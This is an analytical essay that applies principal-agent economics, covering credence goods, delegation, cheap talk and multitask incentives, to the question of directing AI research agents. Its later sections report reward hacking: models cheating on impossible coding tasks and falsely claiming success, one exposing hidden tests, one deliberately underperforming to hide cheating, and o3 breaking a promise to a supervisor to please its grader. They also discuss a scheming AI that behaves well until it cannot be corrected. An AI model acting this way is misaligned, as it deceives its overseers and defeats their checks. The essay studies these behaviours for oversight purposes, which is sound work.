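### Liability and licences

Liability worked so well in the laboratory partly because the experiment's rules made undertreatment impossible. Outside the laboratory, it works only if someone can prove that the expert failed and the expert has something to lose. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss finding that ordinary people are a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* adds that lawyers and their families have operations about as rarely as doctors' families do. Surgeons may be more careful with patients who know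 how to sue, although lawyers also differ from the average patient in other ways.

An AI research agent has no money or career to lose. Its developer may be liable to customers, but a company that uses its own model for its own safety research has nobody to sue. The company can still imitate the laboratory's rule wherever a machine can check the result, for example by refusing any code that fails its tests or any proof that a proof checker rejects. This does not cover fuzzy tasks, because a machine cannot check their results.

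Licensing requires examiners who understand the work. It might have helped the computer owners. About a quarter of the shops failed to fix a fault that an expert should be able to diagnose in under ten minutes, and Bindra and colleagues suspect incompetence, since almost anyone can open a repair shop. But qualifications don't guarantee honesty or effort, as the dentists show. Gottschalk and colleagues summarise an audit in India by Das and colleagues, in which private providers without medical qualifications treated patients as well as public providers did because they put in more effort. About 70 per cent of all the providers gave unnecessary treatment.

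Developers test a model before releasing it, much as a medical board examines a candidate, but they can repeat the tests thousands of times, which no board could do. The tests can establish that the model is competent at tasks whose answers the examiners know, but a competent model that was scheming would pass them too.

### Track records

Track records help when they contain reliable information about the quality the buyer cannot see. Kerschbamer and colleagues compared computer repair shops' prices with their ratings on Yelp, a review site that separates reviews it considers trustworthy from the rest. Shops with better trustworthy ratings charged less for the same repair. Among the reviews that Yelp did not recommend, better ratings went with higher prices. Most customers wrote about friendliness and whether the repair worked, and said little about price. Although they could not judge whether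 a price was fair, their trustworthy ratings were still a clue to which shops charged less.

An expert can also earn a good reputation by giving people the verdict they want. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that California car owners were 30 per cent more likely to return to an emissions inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. A company that keeps using whichever model approves its safety plans would create the same incentive to give favourable verdicts.

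Directors can build a much longer record for an AI research agent than for any employee by running it on thousands of past problems whose answers are now known. The record is weaker evidence about a successor model, which may have learned to behave differently, and about kinds of work whose quality nobody has established.

A reputation also records only how an expert behaved while someone could still respond. Erlei and Meub explain why, in theory, reputation should not restrain selfish sellers in a game with a known last round. A seller has no reason to be honest in round 16, the last round, because no later sale depends on it. Buyers therefore expect cheating in round 16 regardless of what came before, which removes the reason to be honest in round 15, and so on back to the start. Human sellers do not reason so strictly, and in the laboratory reputation did reduce overcharging. The scheming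 AI that Cotra describes has a more favourable last round, which comes when it calculates that people can no longer correct it. Its incentive changes only then, and it loses nothing by behaving well throughout training.

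## Who decides when the subordinate is better informed

After choosing an expert, a director has to settle which decisions to keep. Keeping the right to decide does not guarantee control. Top executives often approve their divisions' projects without much examination, and a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model of the gap between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always reverse the agent's choice, but she will usually let it stand if the agent knows much more than she does and their aims do not conflict too badly.

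### The principal's payoff

In the model, a principal and an agent can carry out one project or none. The projects look identical at first, and doing nothing is worth zero to both parties. Some projects are bad enough that neither party would pick one at random. Both then investigate. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth and otherwise learns nothing, while the agent has probability e of learning the same. Either can raise their own probability by working harder, but greater effort subtracts more from their payoff.

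The principal's best project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite project is worth α·B to her on average, where α is their congruence, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If she holds formal authority, her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − cost of learning

The first term covers the cases in which she knows the answer and picks her best project, whatever the agent recommends. The second covers the cases in which only the agent knows the answer and she approves his favourite. If neither knows the answer, they do nothing and she gets zero, so those cases add no term. The last term is the time and effort she spends investigating.

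An uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal because her alternatives are worse. Picking a project herself risks a bad one, and doing nothing is worth zero. The project the agent proposes is worth α·B to her, which is more than zero even when congruence (α) is low.

Suppose that B is 100, e is 0.9 and α is 0.6, and ignore the effort of learning. A principal who learns the answer one time in ten (E = 0.1) expects 10 from the cases in which she knows it and 48.6 from those in which she relies on the agent, or 58.6 in total. The agent really decides in 81 per cent of cases. If E falls by nine-tenths, to 0.01, her payoff falls by only about 7 per cent, to 54.5. But if E stays at 0.1 and α rises to 0.9, she expects 82.9. With α still at 0.6, she would have to know the answer about 63 per cent of the time to expect as much.

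A director with an able subordinate may therefore gain more from congruence than from knowing more. Wentworth's argument about the ignorant client supports the opposite conclusion, partly because Aghion and Tirole leave out his main worries. Their agent either knows the value of every project or knows that he knows nothing. If he knows nothing, he prefers to admit it, since a project chosen blindly could hurt him too. The model therefore has no agents who fake expertise or are confidently wrong. The principal also knows how congruent the agent is, which a director of AI research agents does not.

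### When the agent's favourite project can do harm

The example also depends on the agent's favourite project never doing the principal serious harm. In a simple version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, one worth B to the principal and the other worth nothing, and α is the probability that both parties prefer the same one. When they disagree, a principal who approves the agent's choice misses out on B but loses nothing. Aghion and Tirole recognise that an agent might sometimes impose very bad decisions, and give this as a reason for the principal to keep formal authority.

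A bad recommendation in alignment research could be far worse than none, for example if it led a company to deploy a scheming model. To allow for this, suppose the principal loses L whenever she approves the agent's favourite and it differs from hers. The agent's proposal is then worth α·B − (1 − α)·L to her instead of α·B. If B is 100 and e is 0.9, as before, a principal who approves every proposal she cannot judge can expect the following payoffs.

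| Congruence (α) | Loss when preferences differ (L) | Payoff if E = 0.1 | Payoff if E = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 58.6 | 54.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 82.9 | 81.2 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 26.2 | 18.8 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | −265.4 | −301.9 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1.9 | −7.9 |

With a loss of 1,000, even a congruence of 0.9 is too low for rubber-stamping. The principal would do better to refuse every proposal she cannot judge, which would give her 10 if she knows the answer a tenth of the time. Approving those proposals is worthwhile only if L is below α·B/(1 − α), which is 150 when α is 0.6, 900 when it is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99. If a mistake could do thousands of times as much harm as a success would do good, the director would need more congruence than anybody could establish by watching a few hundred decisions.

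The principal's knowledge becomes valuable again in this version, particularly her ability to recognise harm. In the last row of the table, where E is 0.1, her payoff rises from 1.9 to 74.8 if she can stop nine in ten harmful proposals without blocking any good ones, even though she knows no more than before about which project is best.

She can also make the agent do some of this work. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed principal can approve a proposal only if the agent supplies evidence that rules out the harmful project. The evidence has to be what they call hard information, which she can verify without effort. A computer-checked proof comes close. An AI research agent's judgement that a new model is probably not scheming is soft information, so she can treat it only as a suggestion.

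### Overload, urgency and many superiors

A subordinate gains real authority whenever the superior has less chance of learning the answer. The most common reason is overload. A principal with more subordinates has less attention for each, but she may still want more of them. In the original example without harm, suppose she moves from one agent to ten and her chance of learning the answer on each project falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Each project is now worth 54.5 to her instead of 58.6, but the ten together are worth about 545. If α is 0.9 and L is 1,000, the same expansion turns an expected gain of 1.9 into a total expected loss of 79, unless she stops approving what she cannot judge.

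Aghion and Tirole go further and show that a firm at its best size is always overloaded, meaning that one more employee would reduce its profit if everyone else behaved as before. This is because a busy superior interferes less, so her subordinates show more initiative. She could get the same effect by promising not to interfere, but they might not believe her unless her workload made the promise credible.

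Urgency has a similar effect. In one version of the model, the principal starts to investigate only when the proposal arrives, and each day of delay costs her a day's profit from a product that will soon be obsolete. The shorter the product's life, the less she investigates, and if congruence is high enough she approves at once. Company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only once the document is finished are usually in this position. An agent whose favourite project differs from the principal's might delay his proposal so that she has less time to examine it. She should therefore look harder at late proposals, such as a safety assessment that arrives just before a release.

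Adding superiors does not always increase supervision. If several partners share a project's profit equally, each gets only a fraction of the value of their own checking and may leave it to the others. In one standard case, Aghion and Tirole find that adding partners reduces the total amount of checking. The total can rise instead when each person can easily do a little checking but soon reaches a limit. Superiors who want different things may check more carefully because they do not trust one another's recommendations, or the agent may play them off against each other.

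### Initiative and control

The argument for giving up formal authority is that the agent then works harder. An agent who expects the principal to investigate and overrule him has less reason to look for a good project. But if she gives him the right to decide, she can no longer overrule him when both know the answer.

Suppose again that B is 100, e is 0.9, α is 0.6 and E is 0.1, with no harmful projects. If the principal delegates and nobody changes how hard they work, her payoff falls from 58.6 to 55. Delegation benefits her only if it raises the agent's chance of finding the answer from 90 per cent to more than about 97 per cent. If his chance had started at 50 per cent, it would only need to rise to just over 54 per cent. Delegation is therefore most useful for motivating an agent who is not trying very hard.

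Checking does not always conflict with initiative. Aghion and Tirole expect closer checking to improve behaviour when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. Similarly, checking whether an AI research agent ran the tests it reported need not discourage it from looking for good ideas. Overruling its choice of experiments is closer to the situation they model, but only if the agent's effort depends on how likely people are to accept its proposals. Developers can also change that effort through training or by letting the agent run for longer, so they have less reason than a manager of people to grant formal authority as an incentive.

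*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested the model with people playing for money. Principals delegated in only about 40 per cent of the cases where doing so would have raised their expected earnings. They had fairly accurate beliefs about how hard the agents would work, so pessimism about effort does not explain their reluctance. A dislike of being overruled seems to have contributed, since principals were less likely to delegate in the round after an agent overruled them. Whoever held authority investigated more than the theory predicted. Depending on the version of the game, between 30 and 50 per cent of subordinates made no effort, although a small effort cost almost nothing.

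When the experimenters changed the payoffs, behaviour still changed in the direction the model predicted. The results suggest that human directors may keep formal authority for longer than pure calculation would justify. This cost the players money, but such caution could be useful where an agent's choice might do serious harm, provided that directors also keep learning enough to know when to overrule the agent.

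### Asking for advice

A principal can also ask the agent what he knows and then decide for herself, but he may prefer not to tell her. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can have background information that would make the principal's own investigation easier. If she learns the answer, she picks her favourite project, which gives him a share β of what he would get from his own favourite. If she does not, he gets his favourite whenever he has found it, which happens with probability e. He therefore volunteers the information only if β is greater than e. An agent who finds the answer 90 per cent of the time will share his background information only if the principal's favourite project gives him more than 90 per cent of what his own would. More capable subordinates therefore have more reason to withhold information from their superiors, unless the two sides want nearly the same thing.

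Even an agent who does answer may answer vaguely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when an informed sender's preferences differ from those of the person acting on the message, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

For example, suppose a researcher knows what percentage of a computing budget a project needs, while the director considers every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely. The researcher always wants 10 points more than the project needs, and the director knows this. Each wants to minimise the square of the distance between the budget she gives and their own ideal figure. If she believed his figures, he would add 10 to each, and if she subtracted 10 to correct for this, he would add 20. No precise report is believable, but he can credibly tell her whether the need is below or above 30 per cent. She then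 gives 15 per cent for "below" and 65 per cent for "above". A researcher whose project needs exactly 30 wants 40, which is 25 points from either budget, so he is indifferent between them. If the project needs less than 30, he prefers the smaller budget, and if it needs more, he prefers the larger one, so he tells the truth.

If his bias were 1 point instead of 10, he could use seven distinguishable messages. Sobel and Crawford found more generally that advice becomes more informative as preferences become more similar, if the two sides settle on the most informative way of communicating, which they may not. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* note that there is always another stable outcome, called babbling, in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them.

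Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared asking an agent for advice with letting the agent decide. He showed that delegation is better for the principal as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the budget example, where the researcher has a bias of 10 points, a director who asks for advice misses the right figure by about 18 points (the root mean square error), while one who delegates misses it by 10. With a bias of 1 point, the error is about 6 points if she asks for advice and 1 point if she delegates. But if she already knew that the project needed between 40 and 60 per cent, she could choose 50 and miss by about 6 points, which is better than delegating to a researcher with a bias of 10.

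Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. A human veto can therefore have drawbacks as a safeguard, since an agent may propose what will get past the veto instead of what he thinks best. But people want a veto over AI systems mainly in case a system is scheming, which would be an extreme conflict.

The advantage of delegation over advice disappears for some decisions. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject*, studied a principal who can only approve or refuse a project. If she has no information of her own and the agent's bias is small, asking for advice leads to the same outcome as delegating, and she accepts more bad projects as the bias grows. Whether to deploy a model is also an approve-or-refuse decision. A director who relies entirely on an AI research agent's recommendation has in practice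 delegated the decision to it, even if a person signs the approval.

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) examines a conflict of interest that depends on something only the worker knows. In that case, either advice or full delegation can be better. In the experiment, a worker knew which of four situations had arisen. In three of them, the worker and manager wanted the same project out of three. In the fourth, the manager's best project was the worker's worst, and vice versa. The manager could ask for advice or delegate, and could remove projects from the worker's options before delegating.

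Removing the third project protected the manager in the conflict situation, where that project would have earned her 10 points and the compromise earned her 80. But removing it lost her 90 points in the situation where both sides wanted it. Managers who had to delegate left all three projects open 66 per cent of the time when the chance of conflict was 25 per cent, 14 per cent of the time when it was 40 per cent, and 13 per cent of the time when it was 60 per cent. Restricting options suits a director who cannot identify the best method but can name a few unacceptable actions.

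Workers who gave advice were mostly truthful when their interests matched the decision-maker's, and distorted the facts when their interests differed. Overall, their advice was more informative than the simplest version of the theory predicted. This is encouraging for ordinary work, but not for the rare question on which the adviser's interests differ.

### Deciding when to delegate to AI

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems whose beliefs, values and abilities are all uncertain. They first suppose that the AI system shares the principal's values and ask when she should be willing to delegate every possible decision to it. The condition, which Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021, is total trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t, learning that the system expects X to be at least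 t must lead the principal to expect at least t as well. In symbols, with 𝔼 for the system's expectation and 𝔼π for the principal's, the condition is

𝔼π[X | 𝔼(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

She needs this because a single exception would mean that there is some decision she should keep for herself. Suppose she would expect only 80 from a project after learning that the system expected at least 90. If the system could choose between that project and a certain 90, it would take the project whenever its own estimate was above 90, and in those cases she would rather have the certain 90.

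The condition is even stricter when values may differ too. If the principal is willing to delegate across a rich enough range of decisions, she must come to share the system's preferences between actions once she learns its beliefs and values. This amounts to near-perfect alignment. The theorem applies to systems that consistently maximise expected value, which real AI systems may not do. Herrmann and colleagues expect the problem to be harder with opaque systems.

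Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she decides alone, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can learn one value that the box does not contain before he chooses. If he wanted exactly what she wants, his choices would give her about 2.33 on average. But an open box gives him either 4 more or 3 less than it gives her, with equal chances, and only he knows which. His choices then give her only about 1.92. She loses slightly more from his misalignment than she gains from his information, so she should decide for herself.

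Misalignment can be worth accepting when the system has greater reach, meaning it can access options or problems that the principal cannot. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three kinds of box and Bob to those three plus two better ones. If each kind is equally likely to come up, Alice earns 0.67 on average by herself and 1.9 through Bob, so she would gain from using him even if he took a fee of 1. In the extreme case, even an agent who tried to do as badly as possible for Alice would be worth using if his worst option were better than her best.

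A more capable subordinate can also reach worse options. If one time in twenty Bob found and opened a box worth −100 to Alice, her average would fall from 1.9 to about −3.2. A director who wants to use a capable but imperfectly aligned AI research agent therefore has to estimate the worst it could do in a given task as well as how often it is right. Economists have separate models for principals who do not know what their agents can do, whereas Herrmann and colleagues assume that the principal can at least assign probabilities. They suggest that she could improve her estimates by delegating repeatedly and observing the results, but warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

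## Rewarding the part of the work that can be measured

A director who cannot judge an expert's methods can still reward results. If a research job were a single task with a measurable outcome, she could pay the researcher more for better outcomes and leave the methods to him. But most jobs contain several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. In an alignment team, anyone can count a researcher's experiments or look up a model's score on an honesty benchmark. It is much harder to tell how carefully he read the transcripts, or whether he asked himself if the benchmark measures honesty at all. Rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest, which economists call the multitask problem.

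Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is the dispute over paying schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

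### The multitask model

In the model, an agent divides his effort among several tasks, written as a list t = (t1, t2, …, tn). The effort costs him C(t), in fatigue and lost time, and is worth B(t) to the principal. She cannot see the effort and may never learn exactly what it was worth. She sees only a set of signals:

x = μ(t) + ε

Here μ(t) is the part of the signals that depends on his effort, and ε is random noise. She pays him a salary β plus a bonus for each signal, at the rates listed in α:

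w = α·x + β

Noise makes his pay uncertain. If r measures how much he dislikes risk, the contract is worth this much to him:

α·μ(t) + β − C(t) − ½·r·Var(α·x)

The last term is the extra pay he would need in return for bearing the risk. The principal's expected profit is B(t) minus the expected wage. When the two amounts are added together, the wage cancels out, which leaves their joint gain:

B(t) − C(t) − ½·r·Var(α·x)

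The best contract maximizes this joint gain, given that the agent chooses his effort in his own interest. He will add effort to a task until the burden of another hour equals the bonus he would earn for it.

Suppose first that the job has one task, and that the signal is simply his effort plus noise with variance σ². The best bonus rate is then

α = B′ / (1 + r·C″·σ²)

where B′ is the value of another hour's work and C″ is how quickly each further hour becomes more tiring. If there is no noise, or if he does not mind risk, he should receive the full value of the extra hour. The noisier the signal, the smaller the bonus should be.

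Now add a second task that produces no signal. Let k be the number of hours he takes away from this unmeasured task for every extra hour he gives to the measured one. Leaving risk aside, the best bonus rate for the measured task becomes

α1 = B1 − k·B2

where B1 and B2 are the values of another hour on each task. For example, suppose another hour of experiments is worth 50 and another hour of reading transcripts is worth 80. If each extra hour of experiments displaces half an hour of reading, the bonus should fall from 50 to 10. If it displaces three-quarters of an hour, the formula gives −10, so the principal would do better to penalise experiments, even though they are useful. But if running experiments made the reading easier, k would be negative and the bonus should exceed 50.

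The right reward for experiments therefore depends partly on what else the researcher could have been doing. Counting the experiments more accurately doesn't correct the problem.

Holmstrom and Milgrom remark that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis. In simpler models, a principal can solve the incentive problem for an agent who does not mind risk by charging him a fixed fee and letting him keep all the profits. That fails when nobody can measure the profits well enough to hand them over. An AI research agent has no income to worry about, so the terms containing r disappear, but k·B2 remains. Like those profits, the value of a sound judgement about whether a new model is safe is very hard to measure.

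### When a salary beats a bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker enjoys working up to a certain point and needs an incentive only to work more than that, whereas economic models often assume that people work only when someone pays them for extra effort. They also suppose that he cares about the total attention he gives to the job but not about how he divides it among tasks.

On a fixed salary, such a worker does as much as he enjoys and is willing to divide his attention as the principal asks. Once she offers a bonus for the measured task, only attention to that task earns him extra money, so he works longer and attends to nothing else.

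This can reduce the value of a research project. Suppose that value is 100·√(t1·t2), where t1 is the attention a researcher gives to experiments and t2 is the attention given to checking what they mean. The director can count experiments but cannot measure the checking. A salaried researcher gives the project one unit of attention in total, and a bonus for experiments raises the total to 1.4.

| Pay and division of attention | Experiments (t1) | Checking (t2) | Value |
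|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, even division | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Salary, mostly experiments | 0.9 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Bonus, what the director hoped for | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70 |
| Bonus, what the model predicts | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus, with 5 per cent kept for checking | 1.33 | 0.07 | 31 |

The director gets 40 per cent more attention from the researcher, but the project is worthless. This holds even if she counts the experiments perfectly and he does not mind risk. The result would be less severe with a conscientious researcher. If he kept at least 15 per cent of his attention for checking, the bonus would beat a salary under which he divided his attention evenly between experiments and checking. The result also assumes that experiments are useless without any checking, which is too strong for many jobs. But a thousand experiments on a benchmark that measures the wrong thing could be worse than useless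 if a company relied on them in deciding to release a model.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why bonuses are rarer than simpler theories predict. Home remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays can badly disrupt a household. Homeowners also want courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can specify and monitor their quality, and contracts for them commonly reward punctuality. In fast food, franchisees pay royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profits. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, which gives them a reason to protect it. These patterns fit the model, but they could have other explanations.

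The closest equivalent to paying an AI research agent a salary is giving it a job without training it on a score for that job. The agent then relies on habits from its earlier training. This avoids distorting the agent's attention, but the director benefits only if those habits are good.

### Restricting and separating tasks

A principal who cannot reward an important task can make the alternatives less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest forbidding competing activities as one remedy. They assume that banning an activity is easier than limiting it. For example, an office might prohibit personal telephone calls because it could not enforce a rule limiting them to 2 per cent of working hours.

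Whether a principal should ban an outside activity depends on how strongly she can reward the main job. Suppose an hour on that job is worth 10 to her, and t hours on a personal project are worth 20·√t to the agent. He works on the project until another hour on it is worth no more to him than the bonus for an hour of the main job. With a bonus of 8 an hour, he spends about 1.6 hours on the project, which gives him 25 and loses her work worth about 16, so both can gain if she allows it and pays a lower salary. With a bonus of 4, he spends 6.25 hours on it, which gives him 50 and loses her work worth 62.5, so she should ban it. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a response to work that managers find hard to measure and reward.

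The developer of an AI research agent can impose restrictions that no employer could, such as keeping the scoring code out of the agent's workspace, preventing the agent from editing its own tests, and recording every command. These restrictions remove particular ways of raising a score without doing the work. They cannot make the agent check an interpretation carefully, because carelessness is not an action the developer can block.

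The other remedy is to put measurable and unmeasurable tasks in separate jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, two workers of identical ability should specialise. One does the tasks that are easy to measure, works harder and receives strong incentives, while the other does the tasks that are hard to measure and receives weaker incentives. Part of the formal argument concerns the cost of risk, which does not apply to AI systems. But separating the jobs also leaves the worker with strong incentives no unmeasured task to neglect, and this simpler advantage does apply to AI systems.

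In the numerical example, two salaried researchers who each split their attention evenly between experiments and checking produce a total of 100. If one is paid a bonus to work only on experiments and gives them 1.4 units of attention, while a salaried colleague gives one unit to checking, they produce about 118.

Some tasks are hard to divide between workers. Whoever runs an experiment also decides how carefully to run it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a worker may always be able to trade care for speed. If two AI research agents run on the same model, training that model on scores for experiments also changes the agent that does the checking, whereas paying one employee a bonus does not change a colleague's character. Separate jobs may therefore require separately trained models.

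### Rewards for research and discovery

Worthwhile research often fails, so rewarding early results discourages people from attempting it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding biomedical scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, gives scientists five-year appointments, lets them change direction and reviews them leniently at first. If it does not renew an appointment, it phases out the money. Ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health usually pay for a specified project over three to five years, and the money stops if the scientist fails to win a renewal.

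The Institute chooses outstanding scientists, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate the effect of its funding. Azoulay and his colleagues instead compared its appointees with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighting this group to resemble the appointees before their appointment. They estimated that the Institute's funding increased a scientist's total publications by 39 per cent and publications in the top 1 per cent by citations by 96 per cent. The appointees also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment.

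The Institute's appointees produced more hits and more flops, which suggests that they took greater risks. This pattern is harder to explain if the Institute had merely picked people who were about to succeed. But appointees received freedom, money and prestige along with tolerance for failure, and we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

A laboratory experiment isolates the effect of payment better. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, had people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing a location, a recipe and a price. At the start, players received a letter from a previous manager describing a reasonably profitable strategy in the business district, but a stand at the school could earn much more. Some players received a fixed wage, others half the profits from all 20 rounds, and others half the profits from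 only the last ten.

By the final round, about 80 per cent of the players paid only for the last ten rounds were selling at the school, compared with about 60 per cent of those on a fixed wage and 40 per cent of those paid for every round. Players paid for every round lost money whenever they tried something that failed, so they tended to stay near the strategy in the letter. The experiment favours rewarding late success over paying no bonus, but in the experiment profits were an accurate measure of success. A director who rewards the eventual value of a safety method needs a way to measure that value.

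Cash bonuses for publication reward a measure that is easier to observe but less closely tied to the value of the work. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, examined submissions to the journal *Science* from different countries over about a decade. Cash bonuses were associated with about 46 per cent more submissions, but the number of accepted papers did not rise to match. Researchers apparently sent the journal more work that had little chance of acceptance, which editors and reviewers then had to sort through. Countries that introduced bonuses may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the lemonade experiment. A director of AI research agents could face the same problem on a larger scale, since an agent can produce another paper far faster than a reviewer can read it.

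### Yes men

Sometimes a manager can check an expert's report only against her own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled a manager who asks a worker to investigate a question on which she also has some evidence. Nobody can verify the answer, so she judges the worker's diligence by how close his report comes to her view. This makes some sense, because two people who investigate the same question carefully should tend to reach similar answers. But a worker who has some idea of her view can improve his rating by moving his report towards it.

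Suppose the manager and the worker have equally reliable evidence on how much a new training method reduces deception. Hers points to 20 percentage points and his to 10. A colleague has told him that she thinks the answer is 20. If the error variance of such rumours is half that of his own evidence, his best prediction of her view gives 80 per cent weight to the rumour and 20 per cent to his evidence. He reports that prediction, which is 18. If he had reported 10, she could have averaged the two findings and settled on 15. Instead, she takes his 18 as independent support for what she already believed.

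If the rumour is much less accurate, with an error variance eight times that of his evidence, he reports 12. A worker who knows nothing of her view has no reason to shade his report. The problem therefore gets worse as subordinates get better at working out what the boss thinks, and capable subordinates tend to be good at this.

The manager could pay him a fixed wage, which would remove his reason to agree with her. It would also remove his financial reason to investigate, so in Prendergast's model she has to accept less effort to get more honesty.

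People who rate AI answers they cannot check are in this manager's position. Keeping a director's opinion out of the instructions helps in one conversation, but a model trained on many thousands of ratings can still learn the opinions its raters share.

### Rewards that change the worker

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus changes what the worker does while his tastes and abilities stay the same. An employer who discovers that a bonus was a mistake can withdraw it and expect the worker to return to his old habits. In reinforcement learning, scores from a grader, usually an automated one, change the AI model itself. The new tendencies remain after training ends and the scoring stops.

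Some of those tendencies are forms of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29 per cent of samples. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they do not show which model is more honest.

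Impossible tasks make this behaviour easy to detect because any claim of success must be false. The models probably cheat less often on ordinary programming work. That is less reassuring about research, where the honest answer may be that nothing worked, because a director often asks for something that may not exist, such as a training method that removes deception without making the model less useful.

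The problem persists in newer models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In its intermediate submissions, the model included code that exposed information about a hidden set of tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In a case that Anthropic documented, a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without authorisation. It reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious and deliberately submitted a worse solution, so a director who investigated only implausibly good results would have missed the cheating.

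Training against the cheating that reviewers notice can reduce cheating and still make what remains more dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues expect training for human approval to concentrate errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers can recognise 80. If training removes 90 per cent of the recognisable errors and none of the others, 28 remain. Reviewers would now miss 20 of those 28, or 71 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before. They would also see errors fall by 90 per cent when the real fall was 72 per cent.

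### Models that aim at the grader

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating, from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A model can do either without the other. In one well-known case, an AI system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points. This was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because the system had no concept of a reward. A model that considers faking a test result, decides that a grader would notice and then does the work properly is seeking reward without hacking it.

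An honest model and a reward-seeking model behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. Some described what OpenAI's grader rewards, and others what users or the company's leadership want. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred one thing and the leadership the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Any difference in the copies' behaviour then indicated whose preference the model followed.

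They trained the beliefs into the models because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as part of a test. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

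The main study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
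|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version therefore mostly did what the grader rewarded rather than what leadership wanted, whether or not that meant being honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

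Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while their choices in conflicts between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear in short programming exercises and in the promise test, but much less certain in two other sets of tasks.

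The figures show what training for results can produce by itself, not how the model customers used behaved, because these versions of o3 lacked the safety training a company would give a model before release. OpenAI's findings from reading models' written reasoning are consistent with this. As training for capability continued, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen. Models may also reason this way without writing it down. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

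*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for a training course, reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One small project on a different model cannot overturn the results for o3, but it suggests that the effect depends on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning a model receives.

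### How unrewarded traits spread

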